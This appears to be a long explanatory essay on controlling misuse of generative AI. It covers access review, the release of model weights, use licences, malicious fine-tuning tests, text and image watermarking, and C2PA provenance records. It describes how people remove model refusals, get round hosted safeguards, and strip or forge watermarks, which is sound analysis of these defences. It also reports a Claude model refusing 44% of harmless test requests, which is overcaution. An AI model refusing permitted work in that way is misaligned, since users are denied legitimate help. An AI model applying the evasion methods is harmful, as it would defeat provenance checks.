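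Even with a high approval rate, the review may have been useful, because it may have discouraged bad applications or improved mediocre ones before they were approved. A better argument for dropping it comes from OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected. It had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had capped the length of outputs because earlier propagandists wrote long articles, but a pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on violations. Reviewers who read a plan in advance can only ask about dangers they have thought of, and they have to believe much of what the applicant tells them. Monitoring shows what people actually do, though sometimes only after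 the harm is done.

Commercial pressure probably mattered too. Three weeks after OpenAI dropped registration, it released ChatGPT, a chatbot that would talk about almost anything.

Under the policy in force since 20 November 2026, OpenAI still requires its prior approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for services that give third parties direct access to its models. An ordinary application built on a model needs no approval.

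### Structured access

Shevlane called the GPT-3 arrangement structured access. A trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Publishing the weights gives people both, whereas a developer who hosts the model can allow some uses without giving anyone a copy.

Withholding part of the information rarely separates good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The missing code blocked good and bad uses alike, and anyone who found a substitute for it could use the model for any purpose. Shevlane regards the staged release of GPT-2 as a similar case. The smaller versions were less useful to propagandists because they were worse at writing in general.

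Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A developer who does not want a model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own copy, either of which would soon let them get round the use controls.

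A host can apply both. Besides logging and refusing requests, it can limit how many each customer sends, which also makes it harder to train a copy on the model's answers. It can give different customers different capabilities and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. It can also let customers fine-tune the model on the host's servers and check the changes they propose. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, for example, it began sorting requests by risk, and an organisation that kept crossing the risk threshold after a warning would lose access to the model, usually after seven days.

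A developer can try to build controls into a model that runs on the user's machine. Shevlane lists several methods, including encrypted weights that work only with a secret key and networks that break if altered. He calls this an uphill struggle because the user controls the computer.

One objection to hosting is that it lets a few companies decide who may use an important technology. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, or that many developers' models could be hosted on a shared platform not run by a company. He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power very evenly. His examples are that making handcuffs widely available does not give everyone the power of arrest, and that an employee cannot install surveillance software on the boss. Publishing weights gives each user freedom to act, but no say over how others act. These replies are reasonable,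 but they depend on institutions that mostly did not exist in 2022; OpenAI itself wrote the rules for GPT-3, judged the applications and earned the revenue.

### Between closed and open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places release methods on a six-level scale. Solaiman had worked on GPT-2's release and was by then at Hugging Face, which distributes open models on its website.

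| Level | Example at its original release | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | Everything, but outsiders cannot examine the model |
| Staged | GPT-2 | Whether to proceed to the next stage |
| Hosted | Midjourney | Who uses it, how much and for what |
| API | GPT-3 | The same, with more room for outside research |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Who receives the first copies |
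| Fully open | BLOOM, from the research project BigScience | Almost nothing |

More openness makes it easier for outsiders to audit a model and harder for anyone to control it. Solaiman found that after GPT-2, developers, especially large companies with powerful models, more often kept their language models closed or limited access to them. The most open systems generally came from groups founded to promote openness.

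Developers can also gate a model at several of these levels, giving access only to selected people. They can later revoke access to a hosted model, but Solaiman warned that gating a downloadable model is unreliable because recipients can pass on the weights. Controls on hosted models can also fail, because users can share passwords or craft requests that get round the safeguards.

### Stable Diffusion and the LLaMA leak

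In 2022 and 2023, the weights of two models spread before their developers intended. Stability AI, a London company, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. The official release followed on 22 August 2022, and Willison (2022) noted a week later that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run the model at home. At the time, OpenAI still controlled access to its competing image generator, DALL-E 2.

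In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed to a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but the files were already circulating through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server.

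Meta vetted applicants for its original LLaMA model, but this did not help once a copy leaked. Meta could not revoke access to a downloaded file the way the host of an online service can cancel a leaked password. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, including most businesses, and relied on a usage policy to forbid harmful uses.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

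Stable Diffusion had come with such rules from the start. Its licence, a Responsible AI License (RAIL), allowed commercial use but forbade, among other things, breaking the law, generating false information and discriminating against people. Stability AI (2023) called it an "ethical use license" in material for a US congressional hearing.

Researchers had proposed these licences in 2018. McDuff and colleagues (2024) estimate that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted them by the end of 2023. Their position paper argues for standardising the rules, which vary between licences. For instance, BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to predict whether someone will commit a crime, and the licence for the language model Falcon has fewer restrictions than Llama 2's.

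The OECD explains that such a licence lets the licensor enforce its restrictions if it identifies a misuse. Identifying misuse is hard when the developer cannot see how people use the model. A harmful text or image may not show which model made it, let alone who ran the model. If the developer does find the person, it has to bring a claim in a court that has authority over them. Even if it wins, or terminates the licence, the person's copy of the model still works. A fraudster who is willing to break criminal law is also unlikely to be deterred by a breach of contract claim.

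In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence and decision-making. Meta's policy forbade military uses, and the company said that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but it had no means of switching ChatBIT off. Meta would probably never have known about the tool if the researchers had not described it in a paper. Within days, Meta announced that it would allow US government agencies and contractors to use Llama for national security. Its policy now permitted some military users and forbade others, but Meta had no technical means of enforcing the distinction.

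Licences still have some effect, but mainly on identifiable users with something to lose, who are not the people most likely to commit fraud. A bank that wants to comply will have its lawyers read the terms, and a company that sells a service built on Llama risks its reputation and assets if it breaks them. A website that distributes models can also cite a licence when it removes a version made for abuse.

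Seven years after use restrictions in model licences were first proposed, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) still called for ways to find out whether users follow them. Some developers have dropped these restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that prohibited certain uses, then released its R1 model a month later under the standard MIT software licence, which has no use restrictions.

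Developers also train open models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights and modest resources can train those refusals away.

### The case for openness

The people who published weights in these years knew about most of these problems and had reasons to go ahead. Solaiman's main concern is concentrated power. Only a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, could build the largest models, and if no one else holds the models, those companies also decide what the models may say to people in other cultures. Outsiders who can examine a model may also find faults its developer missed or did not look for. Stability AI argued that open release lets developers freely adapt a model to new applications.

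The US government weighed these arguments in 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had asked the Commerce Department to study powerful models with public weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 comments in a public consultation. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) accepts that developers lose control of published weights and that licences can be hard to enforce. It also credits open models with spreading AI research to poorer organisations, reducing a few large developers' control of the market, and letting people use a model without sending their data to a third party.

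NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Officials would collect evidence through research and, if appropriate, compulsory audits, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access to models if the risks grew. They would also track how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, because the capabilities of closed models indicate what will soon be public.

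This was a sensible reading of the evidence at the time. Kapoor and colleagues had also found too little research to say how much risk open models added. But monitoring is poorly suited to the release of weights, because a release can't be reversed. NTIA acknowledged that evidence for a restriction might arrive only after someone had built or released a model with the dangerous capability. A restriction could then cover later models, but any already released would stay public. Waiting is still the better policy if the first such model does limited harm, as GPT-2 did, but it is much worse if the harm is a pandemic.

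The plan had little time to work before President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish open models.

### Testing before release

No law limited the publication of model weights, so developers still decided whether to release them, and some began to test beforehand what a hostile user could do with a model. Ordinary safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. They are a poor measure of what an attacker could do with an open model, because the attacker can remove the refusals and then train the model further on a chosen subject.

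OpenAI ran such a test in 2025, before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They acted as a well-resourced attacker and tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text.

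The altered model did worse in both fields than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its high-risk level. It added only slightly to the biology capabilities already available from other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This is a much better test than checking for refusals, and it produces evidence while the developer can still decide not to publish, which NTIA's monitoring could not guarantee. But attackers have unlimited time after the release, and may find better training methods than the testers did. Comparing a model with other open models has another weakness. If every developer asks only whether its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one published, small increases in danger can add up to a large one without any release failing the test. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's high-risk level, guards against this if the company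 is willing to withhold a model that crosses it. The limit matters more as hosted models improve, because open models have been less than a year behind them.

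## 2022 to 2024: statistical watermarks for text and images

Access controls and tests before release limit what people can get from a model, but they do not help a teacher or an editor tell whether a model wrote a finished text. A watermark, which is a signal in the content that a detector with the right key can find, may help with this. The provider of a hosted model can add one to everything the model writes, and because a watermark blocks no requests, it avoids the wrongful refusals of a content filter.

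Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, designed a watermark for OpenAI's language models while working there on leave in 2022. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a November 2022 talk, he said that most of the harmful uses he could think of required concealing the model's involvement. His examples included plagiarism, mass-produced propaganda comments and imitating a person's writing to incriminate them. Other misuse, such as using a model to exploit a software flaw, doesn't require concealment.

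OpenAI could have kept every output in a database and searched it on request, but the results might have revealed what other customers were writing. It could also have relied on a classifier that recognises machine-written text, like the one it built for GPT-2. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson predicted that such classifiers would get worse as models improved, because language models are trained to produce text that a person might have written. People were already finding famous texts, such as the Declaration of Independence, that the available tools misclassified as machine-written.

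### Choosing words with a key

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The soup was", for example, it might give "hot" 50%, "cold" 30% and "salty" 20%. Separate software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A watermark can work by changing only the random draw that selects each token, so the developer need not retrain the model. A pseudorandom function replaces the random numbers used in the draw. Its inputs are a secret key and the last few tokens, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. The same inputs always give the same outputs, so a detector with the key can recompute them from the text alone, without the prompt or the model.

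In Aaronson's scheme, the function gives every possible next token a number *r* between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the largest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the token's probability according to the model. Suppose "hot" has a probability of 0.8 and "cold" 0.2, and the function gives them 0.6 and 0.9. Then 0.6^1.25 is about 0.53 and 0.9^5 is about 0.59, so the software picks "cold". An unlikely token needs an *r* close to 1 to be picked, in this case more than 0.88.

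To someone who cannot predict *r*, each token still appears with exactly its original probability. The chance that a token's *r*^(1/*p*) falls below some value *x* is *x*^*p*. Because the probabilities of all the tokens add up to 1, the chance that every other token falls below *x* is *x*^(1 − *p*). The token therefore wins with probability

∫₀¹ *p* *x*^(*p* − 1) · *x*^(1 − *p*) d*x* = ∫₀¹ *p* d*x* = *p*.

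The detector adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*)) over all the tokens in a text. In text written without the key, each token adds 1 on average. Winning tokens tend to have a larger *r*, so they add more. If the model had chosen between two equally likely tokens at every step, each chosen token would add 1.5 on average, and 200 of them would score about 300. Ordinary text of that length scores about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. A token that the model was certain of adds 1 on average, the same as in ordinary text, so it doesn't help detection.

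The amount of text needed to detect the watermark depends on the text's entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one next token is possible and high when many are about equally likely. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to ln(1/*α*)/*h*², where *α* is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer and *h* is the average entropy per token. Cutting the acceptable error from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the required length, while halving the entropy quadruples it. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype that needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal.

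### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme with a simpler test. At each step, the software uses the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and favours the green tokens. The most basic version bans red tokens, which might prevent "Obama" from following "Barack". A softer version adds a constant *δ* to the model's raw score for each green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any red one by e^*δ*.

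With *δ* = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of 7.4. If the two are equally likely, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the model gives a red token a probability of 99.9%, the software still picks it at least 99.3% of the time. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices where several words would fit.

To test a text, the detector counts its green tokens. If *T* is the number of tokens, *g* the number of green ones and *γ* the share that would be green by chance, the test statistic is

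*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

The score *z* is the excess of green tokens over the number expected by chance, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 130 of the tokens are green. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so *z* ≈ 4.2. Text without the watermark scores above 4 only about 3 times in 100,000.

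Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this threshold on about 500 texts of 200 tokens, which a small open model had written as continuations of news stories. The detector caught 98.4% of them. The average text had about 160 green tokens, more than the 142 that their theory guaranteed for text of average entropy. Most of the texts it missed had low entropy, often because the model had reproduced a passage from its training data nearly word for word.

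The detector's false positive rate is low and can be calculated, which is a large advantage over a classifier. If 100 documents in a million carry the watermark, roughly three quarters of the documents this detector flags are watermarked, whereas with a false positive rate of 1%, nearly all would be false alarms. The calculation of the false positive rate assumes that each token has an independent chance of being green, which is not true if a text keeps repeating a phrase that happens to be green. The detector can avoid most of this error by counting each repeated phrase only once.

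### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with three rounds. The software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It then pairs the candidates, and a function of the key and the last four tokens gives each one a score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score in each pair wins, and the software breaks ties at random. The four winners go on to a second round with new scores, and the winner of the third round becomes the next token.

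The detector averages the scores that a text's tokens would have received in every round. Ordinary text averages 0.5. If the model was choosing between two equally likely words, the winner has a first-round score of 1 in 62.5% of cases. Half of the pairs contain the same word twice, so the winner scores 1 half the time, as in ordinary text. In the other half, the words differ, and at least one scores 1 three quarters of the time. Later rounds add evidence, but each adds less than the one before because the earlier rounds have reduced the uncertainty about the word. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Drawing every candidate would then take over a billion per token, so the software can instead calculate the tournament's effect on the probabilities directly. On an open model with 7 billion parameters, this slowed text generation by 0.57%.

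Like Aaronson's scheme, a tournament between pairs preserves the model's probabilities, because the two candidates are independent draws and the key is equally likely to favour either. The green list does not preserve them, so *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls Aaronson's scheme unbiased and the green list biased.

However, "unbiased" has several meanings. In the weakest sense, a single token has the right probability when averaged over all possible keys. A provider normally keeps the same key, so if the same four tokens occur twice in an answer, the watermark favours the same words again and can push the text into a loop. SynthID-Text prevents this by sampling without the watermark whenever the last four tokens have already occurred in that answer. Each whole answer then has its original probability, again averaged over keys. Different answers to the same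 question still resemble one another more than they would without the watermark. Google could also keep track of contexts from earlier answers, but this would make detection less reliable and require more computation.

| Scheme | What the key does | Effect on the model's probabilities | What the detector measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's | Supplies the numbers for the draw | None for a single token | Sum of ln(1/(1 − *r*)) |
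| Green list | Picks the tokens to favour | Raises those of green tokens | Number of green tokens |
| SynthID-Text, as used in Gemini | Scores the candidates in a tournament | None for a single answer | Average score |

In its developers' tests, SynthID-Text's watermark was easier to detect than Aaronson's in text of the same length, particularly when entropy was low. Using more than two candidates per match makes the watermark even easier to detect, but it changes the model's token probabilities and reduces text quality somewhat.

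Before using the watermark in its chatbot Gemini, Google tested it on real users. Google sent a random share of queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to one without it, then compared how often users clicked the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference for either on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

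The experiment provides strong evidence that the watermark does not noticeably harm answers, at least for chatbot users in 2024. Few users rate any given answer, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable. The experiment did not measure how well the detector works on text that people copied from Gemini, edited and passed on.

### Edited and predictable text

Changing one token can destroy the signal at more than one position, because the detector needs both a token and the tokens before it. In the earlier example, 130 of 200 words were green, treating each token as a word. If someone replaces a random quarter of the words and each mark depends on one preceding word, a mark survives only when both words do, which has a probability of 0.75² ≈ 0.56. The expected excess of green words falls from 30 to about 17, and *z* from 4.2 to about 2.4. If each mark instead depends on four preceding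 words, all five words must survive, which has a probability of 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24, and the expected *z* is about 1.0.

The calculation assumes that edits are independent and that a word is green only by chance once it or its context has changed. Real edits tend to cluster. Someone who rewrites only one paragraph weakens the watermark much less than someone who changes every fourth word.

Longer texts withstand more editing, because *z* grows with the square root of the length. After the same edits, a watermark that uses one word of context would need a text of about 560 words to reach an expected *z* of 4, and one that uses four words would need about 3,200. Aaronson's prototype and SynthID-Text still use four tokens of context. Longer contexts recur less often, which makes the bias harder for readers to notice and for an attacker to learn.

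Short watermarked texts are hard to detect even when nobody has edited them. If 65% of the words are green, *z* is 0.3√*T*, so a 25-word message has a *z* of only 1.5, and reaching 4 takes 178 words. Phishing emails and social media comments are often shorter than that. An investigator who suspects that 100 comments of 25 words each came from one campaign could test them together and get a *z* of 15, but a platform checking each comment as it arrives could not.

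Factual and exact text is even harder to watermark because the model has little choice of words. Aaronson gives the example of a request for the first 200 prime numbers, where perhaps only the spacing could carry a signal. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a line of code that adds up a list of numbers, which a programmer and a model would write the same way. Favouring other tokens could break the program. *CATMark* (2025) describes low *z* scores and missed detections in code. The problem may grow as models improve, because Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models, and models trained on human feedback, tend to leave less uncertainty about the next token.

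None of the three schemes survives thorough rewriting. Aaronson pointed out that a student could ask for an essay in French and put it through Google Translate, or have a weaker model paraphrase it. He thought a watermark might survive such rewriting if it worked on ideas instead of words, but he was unsure whether anyone would want a model that could write in only one recognisable way.

Users who run an open-weight model can avoid the watermark without rewriting the text, because the watermark is added by the software that picks each token, and they can replace that software. Developers can try to put a watermark into the weights instead. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) describes methods that train a model to imitate a watermarked one or add a small secret change to its parameters. The paper also compares all the main families of text watermark with the EU's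 requirements that marks be reliable, interoperable, effective and robust, and finds none that meets all four.

### What the theorems prove

A user without the key might still discover that a watermark exists. If the provider keeps the same key, a given short run of tokens makes the same next words more likely every time, and someone who sends enough prompts could notice the pattern. In 2023, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proved in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* that a watermark can avoid this. Their scheme starts an answer with ordinary random draws. Once this text contains so much randomness that the same passage will practically never occur again, the scheme uses it as the input for the keyed choices that follow. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one, even if the tester chooses the prompts and sends a great many.

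The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but it is a reasonable assumption because most modern cryptography depends on it. A bigger practical limitation is that the answer needs enough entropy for both the opening passage and the signal.

Testing for a watermark from outside is difficult in practice even without such a guarantee. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for one in Anthropic's Claude, whose newer models carry a version of SynthID-Text. He asked a model to write a string of digits and then choose one of four fruits, and checked whether the digits affected the choice. This test detected SynthID-Text on an open model, but not on Claude in any of ten configurations. A redesigned test found an effect on a watermarked Claude model and none on two presumably unwatermarked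 ones. But the watermarked model refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. An open model with no watermark also showed an effect of about the same size.

A watermark that nobody can detect without the key may still be easy to remove. Zhang and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that strong watermarks, which an attacker cannot remove without making the output worse, are impossible under certain assumptions. The result applies to both text and images, and the attacker does not need the key.

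The attacker does need a way to judge whether an output is still a good response to the prompt, and a way to make small random changes that have a fair chance of keeping it good. The attacker makes one change after another and discards those that lower the quality. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates the theorem as also requiring that such changes can lead from any good response to any other. After enough changes, the output is close to a random good response and no longer depends on where the attacker started. A detector cannot flag most good responses without also flagging a great deal of unmarked content, so it must leave this output unflagged.

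Attackers have rough versions of both abilities, because language models can judge and rewrite text, and improving or altering an answer generally takes less skill than producing it. But the models' judgements contain errors that can add up over many steps, and a complete walk may take too long to be worthwhile. According to *Sandcastles in the Storm*, aiming for a response of median quality can also limit the chance of success to about half the maximum.

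Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) ran a version of this attack on images in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*. Fifty rounds of small changes removed the watermark from all 150 images, but only 64 stayed within the limit the researchers had set for difference from the original. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a good image but not the same one. The attack is therefore enough for someone who wants any convincing picture of a flood, but perhaps not for someone who needs a particular face.

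So the assumptions hold only approximately, and a provider cannot use the theorem to estimate how much work it takes to remove a watermark. The theorem does rule out a watermark that withstands every capable attacker. For text, the theorem matters less than it may seem, because paraphrasing with another model is usually quicker than making a long series of small changes.

An attacker could also forge a watermark by putting a company's mark on text that its model did not write, for example to attribute hateful text to OpenAI's model. Publishing the key would let anyone check a text, but it would also make forgery easy and let people edit a text until the detector stopped responding. In 2023, Aaronson did not know how to build a watermark that anyone could check but only the provider could insert. Cryptographers have since worked on this problem. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models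 via Robust Signatures* (2026) cites a publicly detectable scheme by Fairoze and colleagues.

### Watermarks in images

An image has far more room for a signal than a page of text, because small changes to its pixels are invisible. A developer can add the watermark to a finished image or build it into the generation process. *WaveMark* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build it in. One adjusts the last part of the model so that every image carries a signature. The other hides a pattern in the random noise that a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, gradually turns into a picture. The detector runs this process backwards to estimate the original noise, then looks for the pattern.

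Cao and colleagues compared seven image watermarks, including their own, on 100 images each. They measured the share of a hidden message's bits that the detector read correctly; guessing would get about 50%. Most of the watermarks survived ordinary edits. After JPEG compression, the standard way to shrink a photo file, the detector read over 99% of the bits correctly for five of the seven. The lowest score was 79%, for PRC, which is designed to be cryptographically undetectable.

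Deliberate removal was much more effective. One recent method reduced the six older watermarks to between 36% and 61%, while the new one, WaveMark, kept 89%. A second method reduced WaveMark to 54%, though it also changed the images substantially. WaveMark's advantage may not last, since nobody had yet designed an attack specifically for it. Results also vary with the test: a removal method that defeated PRC in all 186 of Goonatilake and Ateniese's images left 91% of the watermark's bits readable in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

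Forgery has worked well against several image watermarks. Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, found that an attacker with a single watermarked image could alter unmarked images so that detectors almost always accepted them as watermarked. An attacker could use this to discredit a genuine photograph by making it look synthetic. They propose varying the watermark with the content of each image, so that a pattern copied from one image does not fit another. Their scheme resisted the attacks they tried much better.

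They also found that one removal attack pushed the hidden pattern towards its opposite, which is also detectable. Detectors for four watermarks nearly always rated the attacked images as less likely to carry a mark than images that had never had one. Their new detector looks for both the pattern and its opposite.

Goonatilake and Ateniese found such traces in the outputs of six removal methods. For each method, they trained a separate detector to distinguish its outputs from ordinary images. With thresholds set for about 1% false positives, every detector caught at least 99% of the processed images. They then examined 750 outputs from five of the methods. Only one output had lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped the new detector.

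These detectors had trained on outputs of the same method they were looking for, an advantage a platform might lack. Recompressing the images weakened the traces, and detection of one removal method fell to 70%. Most alarms would also be false if few images had gone through a removal tool. Goonatilake and Ateniese show that an attacker could in theory remove a watermark without leaving traces, if they were able to replace an image's fine detail with detail typical of unmarked images. For now, a trace is a good reason to look more closely at a suspicious picture.

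### Why OpenAI kept its watermark back

In November 2022, Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include his watermark in future versions of GPT. He thought it might become a standard for every responsible company if it proved cheap and did not harm the text. Press reports in 2024 revealed that OpenAI had decided to withhold its text watermark. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, written in late 2025, Aaronson confirmed that the company had never deployed his method. He wrote that it feared, among other things, that customers would hate the idea of watermarking and move to a competitor.

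Google put a very similar watermark into Gemini, and users' ratings did not change, which weakens any argument against watermarking based on quality or cost. But those ratings measured satisfaction with the answers, not how customers would feel about an employer or teacher being able to identify the text, which was OpenAI's worry.

Google also restricted access to the detector. Aaronson complained that people had to apply to use it and that Google granted access sparingly, so it was little help to the many colleagues who had asked him for a way to catch students using AI. Limiting access makes it harder for people to edit a text until the mark disappears, but it also prevents most readers of marked text from checking it.

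OpenAI's commercial fear was reasonable as long as some competitors did not use watermarks. A student who wants to hand in a machine-written essay can switch to a model without a watermark. The company that adopts a watermark first then loses a customer, and the essay is no easier to detect.

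## 2021 to 2026: signed records of origin and what platforms do with them

A mark that anyone can check but only the provider can add is much easier to make if it sits beside the content instead of inside it. Digital signatures have had this property since the 1970s, and a company can attach one to an image file along with a description of how it made the image. But both the signature and the description can be removed from the file.

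In 2021, six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing a standard for such records, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), now has over 300 members. It calls each record a Content Credential. Cameras can also attach one, so the standard can help show that a photograph is genuine or that an image is synthetic.

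### From the generator to the viewer

If someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street, OpenAI's software makes the picture and writes a list of statements about it, which the C2PA standard calls assertions. C2PA (2025) defines 20 standard kinds of assertion and requires two of them in every record. One describes what the software did, in this case creating an image with a generative model. The other contains a hash, which ties the record to the file.

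A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel in an image gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

The software then combines the statements into a "claim" and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only OpenAI holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key can't be used to make a new signature. The signature check therefore fails if a forger changes "generated" to "photographed", and the hash doesn't match if the forger moves the record to another picture.

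The signature shows which key signed the record, but not who owns the key. The record therefore includes a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to OpenAI. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a bank's website belongs to the bank. Anyone could set up an authority and certify themselves, so the viewer's software also checks whether the authority is on C2PA's list of trusted authorities. C2PA made this list part of its standard in January 2024 and now maintains it through a programme that also assesses whether products follow the standard.

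Certificates expire, and an authority can revoke one early if, for example, someone steals the key. A trusted time stamp can keep a signature valid after the certificate expires, because it proves that the signed file existed before then. C2PA also recommends including evidence that nobody had revoked the certificate when the software signed the file.

Suppose the user then opens the picture in an editing program that supports the standard and removes a parked car. The program writes a new record with a new hash, signs it with its own key and includes OpenAI's record as part of the picture's history. A later viewer can read that history but cannot fully check it, because checking OpenAI's hash requires the original picture, which the new file usually does not contain. The program therefore checks OpenAI's record when adding it and notes the result in the new record, and the viewer has to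 trust the program for this step.

The user then uploads the edited picture to a social network. Ideally, the network keeps the record, signs any changes it makes itself and shows a label. A viewer's checking tool recomputes the hash, checks the signature and traces the certificate back to the trusted list. Other things can happen to the picture along the way:

| What happens to the picture | What a check finds |
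|---|---|
| Nothing | A valid record signed by OpenAI |
| An edit in a program that supports the standard | A valid record signed by the program, with OpenAI's record as history |
| A crop in a program that leaves the old record in place | A record whose hash does not match |
| A screenshot, or an upload that removes the record | No record |
| Someone signs a copy that has lost its record | A valid record from the new signer, if their certificate is on a trusted chain |

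### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed certain statements about a file, and that neither the statements nor the file has changed since. It does not prove that the statements are true or that the picture shows what its caption claims. If a photographer stages a scene, the camera will still sign the photo. C2PA describes its technology as "not a cure-all for misinformation", and the standard lets signers include information from others without vouching for it.

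C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity. This works well when OpenAI signs a statement that its model made an image, because it has no obvious reason to call a photograph synthetic. A statement that a camera took the picture is more useful to someone who wants to deceive, and it is only as reliable as the camera.

A missing record proves very little, since most genuine pictures do not have one. C2PA advises against distrusting a picture because it lacks a record. But viewers may start to do so once records are common, which would make it harder for someone who films police violence on an old phone that can't create them to be believed.

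### Lost records and how to recover them

Records disappear in ordinary use. A screenshot captures the pixels but not the rest of the file. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the data that many platforms rely on. Social networks also strip metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file, to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. Even if a network kept the record, it would usually resize or compress the picture, so the hash would no longer match.

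To make records recoverable, a company can keep a copy of each one in an online database and hide an identifying number in the picture as a watermark. A checker who finds the watermark can look up the record. A checker can also calculate the picture's fingerprint, a kind of hash that stays about the same after small changes to the picture, and search the database for a match. Fingerprinting leaves the picture unchanged, but different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review the match.

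OpenAI has used C2PA records since 2024. On 19 May 2026, it added Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). The watermark contains less detail than the C2PA record but is more likely to survive a screenshot. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, reports that in Google's tests, the version of the watermark for outside partners survived 99.72% of the time across the worst cases of 30 kinds of change, including cropping and compression, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The figure for the next best method was 83.37%. Most of the changes were ones that happen to pictures in normal use, not deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

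OpenAI also opened a public tool that checks an uploaded image for both signals and reports each separately. The company extended it to audio in July and later to PDFs. The tool recognises only OpenAI's own marks, and if it finds none, it gives no verdict on where the file came from. This is the right way to report the result, because another company's model may have made the file or someone may have removed the marks, but it limits how much the tool can help with a suspicious picture.

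*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies add extra protection, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before making a detector public, because attackers can use a public detector to test their edits.

### When accurate marks mislead

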